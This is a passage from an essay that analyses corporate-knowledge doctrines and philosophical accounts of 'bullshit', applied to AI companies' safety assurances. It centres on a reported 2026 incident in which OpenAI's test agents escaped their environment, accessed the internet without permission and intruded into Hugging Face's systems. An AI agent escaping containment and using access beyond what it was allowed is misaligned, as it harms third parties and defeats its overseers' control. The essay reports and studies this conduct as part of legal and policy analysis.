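American federal courts use a broad rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Slabe (2026), a former lawyer and policy adviser, explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court applied the rule to crimes in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The employee's guilty mind counts as the company's, even if the employee is junior or disobeyed orders. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction against Hilton. A purchasing agent at its hotel in Portland, Oregon, had threatened, against his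 superiors' instructions, to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a fund for attracting conventions.

English judges traditionally looked only at the people who directed a company when deciding whether it was at fault. In *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had advertised cheap washing powder but charged a customer the full price, because the store manager had not noticed that the reduced-price packs had run out. The House of Lords held that a store manager was too junior for his fault to be Tesco's, and the company escaped conviction. Parliament began to widen the rule in 2023, starting with economic crimes such as fraud. Under the test Slabe describes, the person who acted must have been a senior manager acting within the scope of her authority.

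Under either rule, the company can be convicted only if an employee is also guilty. Nobody at the imaginary company both knew about the night runs and vouched for constant supervision. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human direction) cannot serve as the guilty employee, because it is not a legal person and the law does not recognize it as having a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating a company's AI as its employee and inferring a culpable state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such patterns may be hard to prove, and that the rule would not take into account how good the company's safeguards were.

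### Adding up what employees know

A federal appeals court, the First Circuit, went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than that from one branch by presenting several checks at once, each for a smaller amount, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the judge fined it $1.24 million. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their work and the knowledge that goes with it. Otherwise a company could protect itself by making sure that no single employee knew all the parts.

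This doctrine of collective knowledge would apply to the imaginary company, since the engineer, the press officer and the head of testing together had all the facts needed to see that the website was wrong. Only the company would be responsible, because no employee had all of those facts.

Critics object that nobody knows what facts imply until someone puts them together. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that courts and commentators had misread the bank's case, which they thought was about willful blindness. The trial judge had also told the jury to consider whether the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In 2010 another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to let the government add up employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for payment. It worried that a jury could find a company at fault by combining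 pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who had never spoken to one another.

The objection is stronger when the charge is deception, because employees who are each honest do not together form an intention to deceive. In fraud cases, many courts therefore look for at least one person who knew the truth and made or approved the statement. Judge Richard Posner accepted in 2008 that a plaintiff might not always need to name that person. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, he wrote, one could safely infer that somebody who approved the announcement knew it was false.

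### Directors and red flags

Directors are even further from the test records. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge considered whether the directors of a health-care company owed it money for failing to prevent illegal payments to doctors, which had cost the company about $250 million. He approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system to bring it important information. Delaware's Supreme Court later ruled that directors may be liable if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring signs of serious trouble, which lawyers call "red flags".

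Either way the directors must have acted in bad faith, so an honest failure to notice a red flag is not enough. Such claims rarely succeed, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had given people listeria in 2015, killing three. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. The directors could not defend themselves by saying the reports had never reached them, because the shareholder's claim was that they had failed to make sure such reports would.

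Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company, usually from the directors' insurers. People harmed by the product get none of it. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas, which includes reporting red flags to the board. A head of security who learned that tests were unsafe and kept it to herself could therefore be at greater legal risk than directors who had a working reporting system but were never told.

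### Officers who did not know

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In January 1972 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him after finding rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. He consulted a vice president, who said the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March and found rodents again. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the food and drug laws, for which he had been fined $250. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew the food was contaminated, only that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation and had not done so. He could have defended himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it.

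Here the officer is personally responsible, whatever he knew. But Park had been warned by the letter about Baltimore and an earlier one about a warehouse in Philadelphia, which the Court thought relevant to whether he could still safely leave sanitation to his subordinates.

The penalty can be much heavier than $250. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg business that caused a large salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated. But the rule depends on the statute, and prosecutors could not use it against the head of an AI company simply because testing went wrong. Slabe instead proposes a new offense for companies. A company whose AI system caused serious harm would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions, much as large British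 companies must now do when someone acting for them commits fraud.

### California's complaint

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the business it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and that in the preceding weeks it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

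Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI could not claim ignorance of the undisclosed incidents once it had counted them. Whether the public figure was deceptive would depend on whether OpenAI presented it as complete and when it found the rest.

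OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a statement to CNBC, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation, while the company says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to.

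The point about other labs has some merit as a complaint about fairness, but it does not answer the charge about OpenAI's assurances. According to Slabe, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the attack on Hugging Face and found three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. If other labs missed intrusions too, that is a reason to doubt that anyone could promise constant oversight.

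No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta is asking for orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money it improperly obtained, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He named no executive as a defendant, though the complaint reserves 100 places for defendants he has yet to identify. In June, Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and Altman personally in a different case about harm to consumers.

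### "Ignored" or "missed"

A person can ignore a sign only if she has noticed it. If she understood that agents were escaping and let the tests run anyway, she was at least reckless, provided the risk was serious and she had no good reason to take it. If she missed the sign, she was at most negligent, and perhaps not at fault. Bonta's phrase covers both possibilities, which is sensible in a complaint written before he has seen OpenAI's internal records. He was less cautious in his newsletter of November 22, which said that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

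*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. According to the summary, an internal team saw in late May that agents were reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents' activity but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

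So employees noticed these signs but may have misjudged them, which is different from ignoring them. The staff who answered the June alert looked into it and reached a decision. If they sincerely thought the danger was small, they made a mistake that may or may not have been negligent. It's easy to judge them too harshly now that everyone knows what happened in July. The late-May observation is harder to excuse as a problem that is clear only in hindsight, because an isolated test environment is meant to keep agents off the internet, and the team had seen that it was failing to do so.

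Executives may still have missed what their staff had noticed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company "knew in late May". That may be correct under the ordinary American rule, which generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs. It does not follow that Altman knew, or that whoever assured the public of constant oversight did. People can also have all the relevant facts for some time before anyone understands what they show. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as models resorting to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

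The most serious evidence about executives comes from a New York Times article, which Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints in part. Months before the attack, two employees told top executives in emails seen by the Times that they feared nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed.

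Those executives received the warning and replied to it, so willful blindness describes their conduct poorly. If the employees' account is complete, recklessness fits better. The emails were about weak monitoring and came before the agents escaped, so they show that the executives were aware of a risk, not that they knew of an escape. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article, gives Pusateri's reply. He said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it needs to improve faster and has slowed some of its AI work.

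The same summary relays employees' statements that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. That would help Altman against a charge of lying about the tests. It would matter much less under some of the other rules:

| Rule | How it might apply to OpenAI | Who would answer |
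|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | An executive read the emails about weak monitoring and then approved an assurance of constant oversight | OpenAI, and the executive |
| English senior-manager rule | The same, if the executive helped to run a substantial part of the company | OpenAI, and the executive |
| Collective knowledge | The team that saw the escapes, the staff who handled the alert and the author of the assurance each had part of the truth | OpenAI alone |
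| *Caremark* | Warnings reached the board and directors consciously did nothing, or the board had no way of hearing about test safety | The directors, who would owe the company |
| *Park* | Altman had the power to prevent the failure, if a law made it this kind of offense | Altman, even if he knew nothing |

California does not need any of these rules to win on its main claim, because a business can break the state's consumer law without intending to deceive. That makes OpenAI's account of how it learned of the attack awkward for the company. If OpenAI heard about it from the victim, days late, this is good evidence that its leaders did not know about the attack while it was happening, but also that nobody was overseeing the tests constantly.

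The *Caremark* row depends on whether bad news could reach the directors. Three employees whom OpenAI fired say the company punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. If the employees are right, others may have learned to keep quiet, and directors who allowed that would have a weak defense in saying that nobody had told them.

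### When executives warn about their own products

On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to block the companies from developing AI models. They allege that the companies "knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders as evidence of what the companies know.

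Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* collects many such warnings. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Mark Zuckerberg, more mildly, has mentioned the need to keep superintelligence under human control. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

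Some of these statements are weaker evidence than others. Altman also said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, which sounds like a joke. Lawyers draft the warnings in stock-market filings broadly, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. An executive might exaggerate the dangers of AI to make her product sound powerful, and then her warning would not show what she believed.

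But suppose that a warning is sincere. A landlord who tells his tenants that old wiring causes fires can't say after a fire that he never considered the possibility, though he may still not have known that the wires in apartment 6 were smoking. Similarly, Amodei could hardly say that he had never imagined an AI catastrophe, but his warning does not show that he knew what any particular model did in a given test. It would not establish willful blindness either, because a general fear is not a specific suspicion, and 25 percent is probably too low to count as a "high probability".

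It might be enough for recklessness, since a one-in-four chance of disaster is a substantial risk. The dispute would then be about whether the risk is justified. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. The nonprofits reply that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing the harm. A court may be reluctant to settle that argument in a case about unfair competition.

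A sincere warning also makes ignorance of the details harder to excuse. On Sarch's view, the duty to inform oneself grows with the stakes, and someone who believes her product might kill millions of people has more reason than anyone to read the test results. The landlord who warned about wiring ought to have inspected apartment 6 sooner than one who knew nothing about electricity. Rivals who said nothing shouldn't escape blame either. If they had the same evidence, they ought to have drawn the same conclusion, and their silence only makes it harder to prove that they did. This answers an executive who objects that the standard punishes candor.

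An executive who publicly warns that her product is dangerous has a defense against a charge that she concealed the general risk. But a warning that AI may someday escape human control does not correct an assurance that today's tests are under constant oversight. A listener could reasonably believe both, and might take the warning as a sign that the company was being especially careful.

### Assessors inside the companies

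A dated report about a specific danger would be much better evidence of what a company knew than an executive's general fears. Outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote one after the attack on Hugging Face. They found that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity, going back to late May, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. In July, OpenAI's leaders could perhaps say they had not realized how easily such signals got lost inside the company, but they have not been able to say so since the findings came out on August 26.

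Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since let assessors work inside the company before anything goes wrong. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

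An assessor's discovery of a problem does not count as the company's knowledge, because she works for someone else. Once she reports it to an employee whose job is to deal with it, the company has notice, and courts can usually determine when that happened. A chief executive who had left testing to others and then received her report would be in something like Park's position after the letter about Philadelphia, with a specific reason to doubt that his subordinates had things under control. If he did not read it, he could truthfully say he didn't know about the problem, but he would have to explain why he had not read a report that his own company had arranged for outsiders to write.

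If OpenAI's agreements with the assessors left some kinds of testing out of scope, a clean report would not cover them, and an executive who cited it as proof that all testing was safe would mislead people. If she had excluded some of the testing because she suspected what the assessors would find, she would be in the same position as Pentalpha with its patent lawyer. Bank examiners have another advantage over METR because they report to a government agency that can order a bank to fix what they find, while METR can only publish its findings.

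A redacted report can still be useful evidence of what a company knew, because someone there must have read the blacked-out passage closely enough to decide to withhold it. A court could later order the company to produce the original and identify who asked for the redaction, and when.

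## Bullshit: speech that does not care about truth

An executive who assures the public that her company's tests are safe, without ever wondering whether that is true, is bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Unlike someone who is willfully blind, she is not avoiding the answer. Emails, alerts and assessors' reports can show what a company's leaders knew, or should have known, when they gave such an assurance, but these records are less useful against her because she may have no belief for them to contradict.

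### From humbug to bullshit

*On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988), first published in 1986, begins with "humbug", an older and politer word. The philosopher Max Black had defined humbug as "deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying", of a person's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes, especially through pretentious words or actions.

Frankfurt explains what Black meant with the example of a man who lies about how much money is in his pocket. A listener who trusts him forms two false beliefs, one about the money and one about his mind, since she also thinks he believes what he told her. A liar mainly wants to create the first kind of belief, whereas on Frankfurt's reading of Black, someone who talks humbug mainly wants to create the second. A Fourth of July orator does this when he praises "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance its founders received. He wants the audience to think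 he is deeply patriotic, rather than to change their minds about American history.

Frankfurt thinks Black came close but missed what makes such talk bullshit. Frankfurt looks for it in a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the 1930s Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out. When he called, she croaked that she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she did not know how such a dog feels.

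Frankfurt admits that hardly anyone would object to Pascal's remark, and that Wittgenstein may have been joking. But if Wittgenstein was serious, Frankfurt thinks he was annoyed that Pascal had not tried to describe her feeling accurately. This differs from lying, because she really did feel bad, and from an honest mistake, which requires trying to be accurate. Frankfurt regards such "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit.

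Frankfurt's bullshitter must also hide her indifference. She presents herself as trying to tell the truth, when she has no interest in either reporting it or hiding it. Friends in a late-night bull session don't meet this condition, because everyone present understands that they are trying out opinions they may not hold, to hear how they sound. A liar also pretends to be telling the truth, but he hides his wish to make his listeners believe something he thinks is false. The bullshitter has to deceive people about what she is doing, but she need not deceive them about the facts or even about her beliefs.

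Some philosophers doubt that bullshit requires concealment. Whitcomb, in *Bullshit Questions*, agrees with Tim Kenyon and Jennifer Saul that bullshit can be bald-faced, meaning that the speaker makes no effort to hide her indifference to the truth and her listeners know about it. An executive would gain little from bald-faced bullshit, because listeners who know she does not care whether her assurances are true will not be reassured by them.

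### Why bullshit can be true

Frankfurt thinks bullshit is phony but not necessarily false, just as a counterfeit banknote can be a perfect copy and still be counterfeit because of how it was made. The imaginary chief executive assured a reporter that supervision was constant because it sounded responsible. That would still have been bullshit if a supervisor had sat through every run.

Bullshit can also take a lot of work. Frankfurt finds the classic examples in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use polls and market research to carefully choose every word for its effect on the audience.

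A liar has to keep track of the truths around his falsehood so that it fits among them, while a bullshitter can make up the context too. In Eric Ambler's novel *Dirty Story*, the narrator remembers his father's advice, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Frankfurt guesses that the father enjoyed having more room to improvise.

Frankfurt argued that people can hardly avoid bullshitting when they have to talk about things they do not understand. Psychologists have since tested this idea in experiments. The head of an AI company may have to answer questions about unemployment, biological weapons and consciousness in a single interview, and it is hard to say "I don't know" to all three.

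### Cohen and the honest disciple

Frankfurt locates the fault in the speaker's mind, while the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, looks for it in the text. Cohen imagines an honest person who reads some bullshit, believes it and repeats it. What she says is still bullshit, even though she cares about the truth.

Cohen was interested mainly in academic writing that is unclear and that nobody can make clear, because any clear version says something else. He borrowed a test for it from a colleague, Arthur Brown, in which the reader adds "not" to a sentence, or removes it, and checks whether the result is less plausible. If it is just as plausible, the reader has not grasped what the sentence claims. For example, if an AI company's website announced that safety is an emergent property of intelligence in dialogue with humanity, the claim would sound about as convincing with "is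 not" in place of "is".

Other defects can make a text bullshit. Cohen mentions arguments that ignore logic or evidence, and speculation that nobody could check, such as the claim that people think about sex much more than they did a century ago.

Cohen concluded that the word "bullshit" covers at least two different things, and did not think he had refuted Frankfurt. He advised critics to attack the bullshit itself before the state of mind behind it, which they cannot see. This is good advice for anyone reading a company's website, because a critic can show that a sentence is meaningless without having to show why anyone wrote it.

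Briciu (2021) objects in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence* that only nonsense satisfies the test, so Cohen's bullshit is nonsense under another name. Johnson points out in *Bullshit Advertising* that the ravings of someone who is mentally ill may be impossible to clarify, but it would be odd to call them bullshit. Frankfurt replied, in a passage Johnson quotes, that writers are unlikely to do "very drastic harm" when nobody can understand them. For AI companies, the more serious limitation is that the test does not cover their most important assurances, because these are clear. For example, adding "not" to "We test our models only under constant supervision" reverses the claim.

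### Bullshitters who are careful about the truth

Thomas Carson objected that some bullshitters care a good deal about saying only what is true. He imagined a politician who opposes abortion but does not want to lose voters who support the right to it. When asked whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, she replies that there are many things to consider, that the Court is a venerable institution, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind.

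*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) quotes the speech in full, and it is a clear example of bullshit. Yet the politician is anxious not to say anything false, because she might be caught doing so on television. Carson gives a similar example of a student who dodges an exam question.

In 2017 Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis revised Frankfurt's account to cover cases like these. They think of conversation as a joint attempt to answer questions. On their definition, a person bullshits if she offers something as an answer to the question under discussion without caring whether her evidence suggests that it is a true or false answer. Carson's politician cares whether each of her sentences is true, but not whether they answer the question. The same goes for a chief executive who, when asked whether anyone watched the night runs, says that safety has been the company's mission since it was founded.

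Their definition also covers what a speaker implies. In one of Whitcomb's examples, a speaker hears that Billy is a good philosophy student, pauses for a long time, and says that Billy's handwriting is good. She implies that he is bad at philosophy. If she does not care whether that is true, she is bullshitting, even if his handwriting is good.

Cova thinks the definition covers too much. In Cova's example, Bob has an illness that gives him very good days and very bad ones. He is tired of people asking how he is, so he always says "fine" without thinking about it. He does not care whether this is true, so he fits the definition, but it seems harsh to call him a bullshitter.

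Cova also thinks that it leaves out some obvious cases. A comedian who had worked as a waiter in France joked about a menu that listed fish and potatoes as "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". A student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet might write on his résumé that he was responsible for data management and integrity in a professor's laboratory. The menu writer and the student both answer the question that readers are asking, and take care to say nothing false. Cova calls this truth-tracking bullshit. On his own account, a claim is bullshit if it seems interesting at first but closer inspection shows that it is not. This fits menus very well, but because it judges only the claim, it does not distinguish the person who inflated it from someone who innocently passed it on.

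Reitsma (2025) returns to the speaker in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*. In his reconstruction of Frankfurt, a liar states the falsehood, while a bullshitter gets her listeners to infer it. He imagines three colleagues making a television commercial for a weight-loss pill that nobody has shown to be safe or effective. The commercial suggests, without saying so, that scientists have approved the pill. Two of the colleagues know that this is dishonest. The third, Edwina, works tirelessly on every word and image but has never wondered whether the pill is safe. All three take part in bullshit as Reitsma defines it, but only Edwina shows the indifference that Frankfurt described, while the other two are misleading people without lying.

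### Lies that are also bullshit

Frankfurt later accepted that one person can be both a liar and a bullshitter, though his essay makes them sound like different people. An advertiser may know that her words are false, and also choose them without caring whether they are true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, ask whether everyday lies are also bullshit. Jerry would rather watch television than go to Ben's house for dinner, so he says that he is having dinner with his mother. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip to Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at this time of year. Both say something they believe is false and want to be believed, but Louise seems more of a bullshitter than Jerry.

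Louise and Jerry could both be called bullshitters, because neither cares about the truth for its own sake. But each wants the listener to accept a particular answer to a question, which happens to be false, and that is a reason to say that neither is bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis took this second view in 2017, but they now explore the possibility that only Louise is bullshitting. Their test is whether the speaker would have said the same thing, for the same reasons, if she had believed the opposite. Louise would have talked about rain to sell the umbrella whether or not she believed it would rain. Jerry would also have said he was having dinner with his mother if he really had been, but his reason would have been that it was true.

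They admit that a critic could say the same of Louise, that if she had believed in the rain she would have mentioned it because it was true. But the test has the advantage of not requiring a speaker with no beliefs on the subject, who may be rare at the top of a company. An executive who knew an assurance was false could be both lying and bullshitting if that knowledge did not influence her decision to give it.

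### Careless and confused speakers

Some people spread nonsense with great sincerity, and Briciu collects examples. A man tours the United States lecturing on a system for beating casinos that he considers flawless but that is full of silly errors. A parent does her own research on the internet and tells everyone that vaccines cause autism. Lisa, excited about a fishing trip to a lake she knows nothing about, exclaims that the fishing there is outstanding.

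None of them is indifferent to the truth, but Briciu thinks they are all bullshitting, because they are careless about the evidence for what they say. Indifference is an attitude, but carelessness is a failure to take care, so someone who cares very much about not infecting other people can still be careless and forget to take precautions. How much evidence a speaker needs depends on the subject. A report in a reliable newspaper is enough for a remark about two parties bickering, but the evidence for a scientific claim has to meet the standards of its field. So an executive who says that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon needs much stronger evidence than her confidence in her team.

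Cova objects to accounts like this because people check very little of what they say. He imagines John, who trusts television documentaries and repeats a claim from one that homeopathy can cure cancer. If he had heard in another that homeopathy does not work, he would have repeated that just as readily. Most people would call only the first claim bullshit, although John would have taken the same care with both. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* excuses innocent repeaters. On its account, someone who passes on a false story from a reputable newspaper is speaking bullshit but not bullshitting, because somebody else produced it.

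Johnson also considers a harder case, a muddled student essay. The student cares about the truth because she wants a good grade and knows her essay must be true, or at least seem true, to get one. But she has not done the work, and her teacher calls the essay bullshit. Johnson classes it as culpably confused bullshit. The teacher would take the word back if he learned that the essay was the best she could do. On Johnson's definition, a person bullshits if she asserts or implies something after inexcusably letting another interest override an impartial interest in the truth. This can happen while she is speaking or earlier, when she forms the belief. An outright assertion counts as bullshit only if she does not believe it is false.

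Clifford's shipowner would be bullshitting if he told the passengers that his ship was sound, because he had based his belief on the cost of repairs. He was also culpably ignorant, and here the two faults are almost the same. One difference is that culpable ignorance doesn't require an audience, so he was at fault before he spoke to anyone.

### An afternoon of testing

Suppose a reporter asks the imaginary AI company how thoroughly outsiders have tested its new model. The company answers, "Independent experts put it through a multistage safety evaluation." This is true, but the experts were two consultants who spent one afternoon asking the model questions, first from one list and then from another.

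Iris, the chief executive, answers the reporter by reading from a card. She has never wondered whether the answer is true and would have read out whatever the card said, but she speaks as if she had looked into the matter herself.

Hugo, the head of communications, wrote the card and gives the same answer to other journalists. He interviewed the consultants and checked every word. He chose "multistage" because he wanted people to imagine months of work.

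Nell, the head of sales, repeats the answer to a hospital that asks the same question. She believes the evaluation took months. The consultants' two-page report is in her inbox, but she has not opened it because she is in a hurry to close the sale.

| Account | Iris | Hugo | Nell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Bullshit | Not bullshit, since he made sure it was true | Not bullshit, since she believes it |
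| Cohen | Not bullshit, since the sentence is clear | The same | The same |
| Carson | Bullshit | Bullshit, since he evades "how thoroughly" | His examples do not cover her |
| Stokke and Fallis in 2017 | Bullshit | Misleading, but not bullshit, since he wants people to accept a particular wrong answer | Not bullshit, since she means to give a true answer |
| Stokke and Fallis in 2025 | Bullshit | Perhaps, if he would have hinted at months of work whatever he believed | Not bullshit, if she would have answered differently had she believed otherwise |
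| Cova | Bullshit, since a grand phrase describes one afternoon | The same | The same |
| Reitsma | Bullshit, like Edwina's | Bullshit, since he insinuates something false | Not bullshit, since she is not trying to deceive |
| Briciu | Bullshit | Misleading, but not careless about the evidence | Bullshit |
| Johnson | Bullshit | Bullshit in what he implies | Bullshit of the culpably confused kind |

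Every account except Cohen's counts Iris as a bullshitter, and Cohen's would exempt anyone who spoke a plain sentence. The philosophers disagree about Hugo and Nell, but much of that disagreement is about what to call "bullshit". Everyone could agree that Hugo deliberately misled people and that Nell should have opened the report.

"Misleading" is a better term for what Hugo did, since he wanted to create a false belief, and "culpable ignorance" is a better term for what Nell did in ignoring the document. Neither term describes what is wrong with Iris, who was not trying to create any particular belief about the tests and would have been equally at fault if the consultants had stayed for a year. That is a good reason to keep Frankfurt's narrower sense of "bullshit", which is how the word is used from here on.

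### Is bullshit worse than lying?

Frankfurt called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". *The Wrong of Bullshit* (2023) finds three reasons in his writings for condemning it. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to depart from it, but a bullshitter ignores it. People who bullshit too much may lose the habit of noticing how things are. Civilized life also depends on respect for the difference between true and false.

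The liar's attention to the truth does not seem to count in his favor, since he uses it to make sure his victim ends up with a false belief. A patient would be better off with a doctor who picked a drug at random than with one who studied the chart and deliberately prescribed the wrong drug.

The claim about habits is a psychological prediction, and Frankfurt's essay offers no evidence for it. *The Wrong of Bullshit* points out that the claim also creates a problem for his definition. A speaker who has bullshitted for so long that she no longer notices her indifference cannot be hiding it, so on Frankfurt's definition she has stopped bullshitting. That would be like excusing drunk drivers who have been heavy drinkers for years. The article's solution is to treat bullshit as wrong when it is negligent, whatever the speaker had in mind. Another solution is to trace her blame back to the years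 when she still noticed her indifference, and to treat those earlier performances as benighting acts.

Frankfurt's point about civilized life is stronger, because it concerns everything a person says and not just one statement. Someone who catches a liar often learns something about the facts. If the liar denied that any agents had escaped, some probably had. But a bullshitter's word was never evidence either way, so anyone who catches her has to check everything else she said on the subject, including the parts that were true. This is a serious loss when the public depends on a few executives for information about dangers it cannot investigate.

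Still, bullshit is not always wrong. In one of the article's examples, a father who thinks nobody can know about an afterlife describes one to his daughter after her dog dies. In another, an intelligence agent has to pose as an expert in a field she knows nothing about. Few people would condemn the father. But executives who give safety assurances can seldom cite compassion or national security as an excuse, and their listeners may use the assurances to decide how much danger to accept.

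Frankfurt noticed that people generally forgive bullshit more easily than lies, but he left readers to work out why. Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, suggests that the context, the wording and the speaker's social position can help a bullshitter evade responsibility. The chief executive of an AI company may have all three in her favor at a product launch, where the audience expects enthusiasm, the script is vague and many guests want to do business with her.

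Reitsma observes that it is also harder to prove that someone insinuated a falsehood than that she stated one, because she can say "I never actually said that!" He thinks bullshitters bear more responsibility because they make this extra work for everyone else. That seems a better reason to watch them closely than to blame them more.

On balance, lying about a known danger is worse than bullshitting about it, because the liar knows that people are at risk and tries to keep them from finding out. But a company whose leaders bullshit all the time may be more dangerous than one whose leaders occasionally lie, because the liars at least know what they are covering up and could act on it.

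### When the statement happens to be true

Suppose again that a supervisor did watch every test, and that the chief executive told the reporter so without knowing or caring whether it was true. The reporter now has a true belief about the tests, so she has not misinformed him about them, but she has misled him about herself. He took her confident answer as a sign that someone had looked into the matter, and may therefore have decided not to call the head of testing. This resembles the pretense of knowledge that Prosser and Keeton described.

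She also took a risk with his beliefs, which were true only by luck. Clifford would have said she was just as guilty as if they had been false. On the moderate view of the lifeguard Anne's case, she is to blame for less, because no harm followed. The law is usually more lenient still, since even fraud by recklessness ordinarily requires a false statement.

She cannot take credit for having told the truth. Stokke and Fallis describe such a statement as only accidentally truthful. If a critic accuses her of bullshitting, replying that every word was correct does not answer the accusation, which is that she did not care whether her words were true. The same would be true if she had promised constant supervision without caring whether she would provide it, and the staff had happened to provide it anyway.

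Her indifference matters most when the facts change. A chief executive who had asked the head of testing in January would know whom to ask again before repeating the assurance in April. One who had never asked would probably repeat it, even if the company had stopped paying its night supervisors in March.

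## Evidence that a speaker does not care about truth

Outsiders have to infer a speaker's indifference to truth from a series of statements, because no document records that she never wondered whether her words were true. They do this by checking whether what she says changes with the facts or with the listener.

### Four signs of indifference

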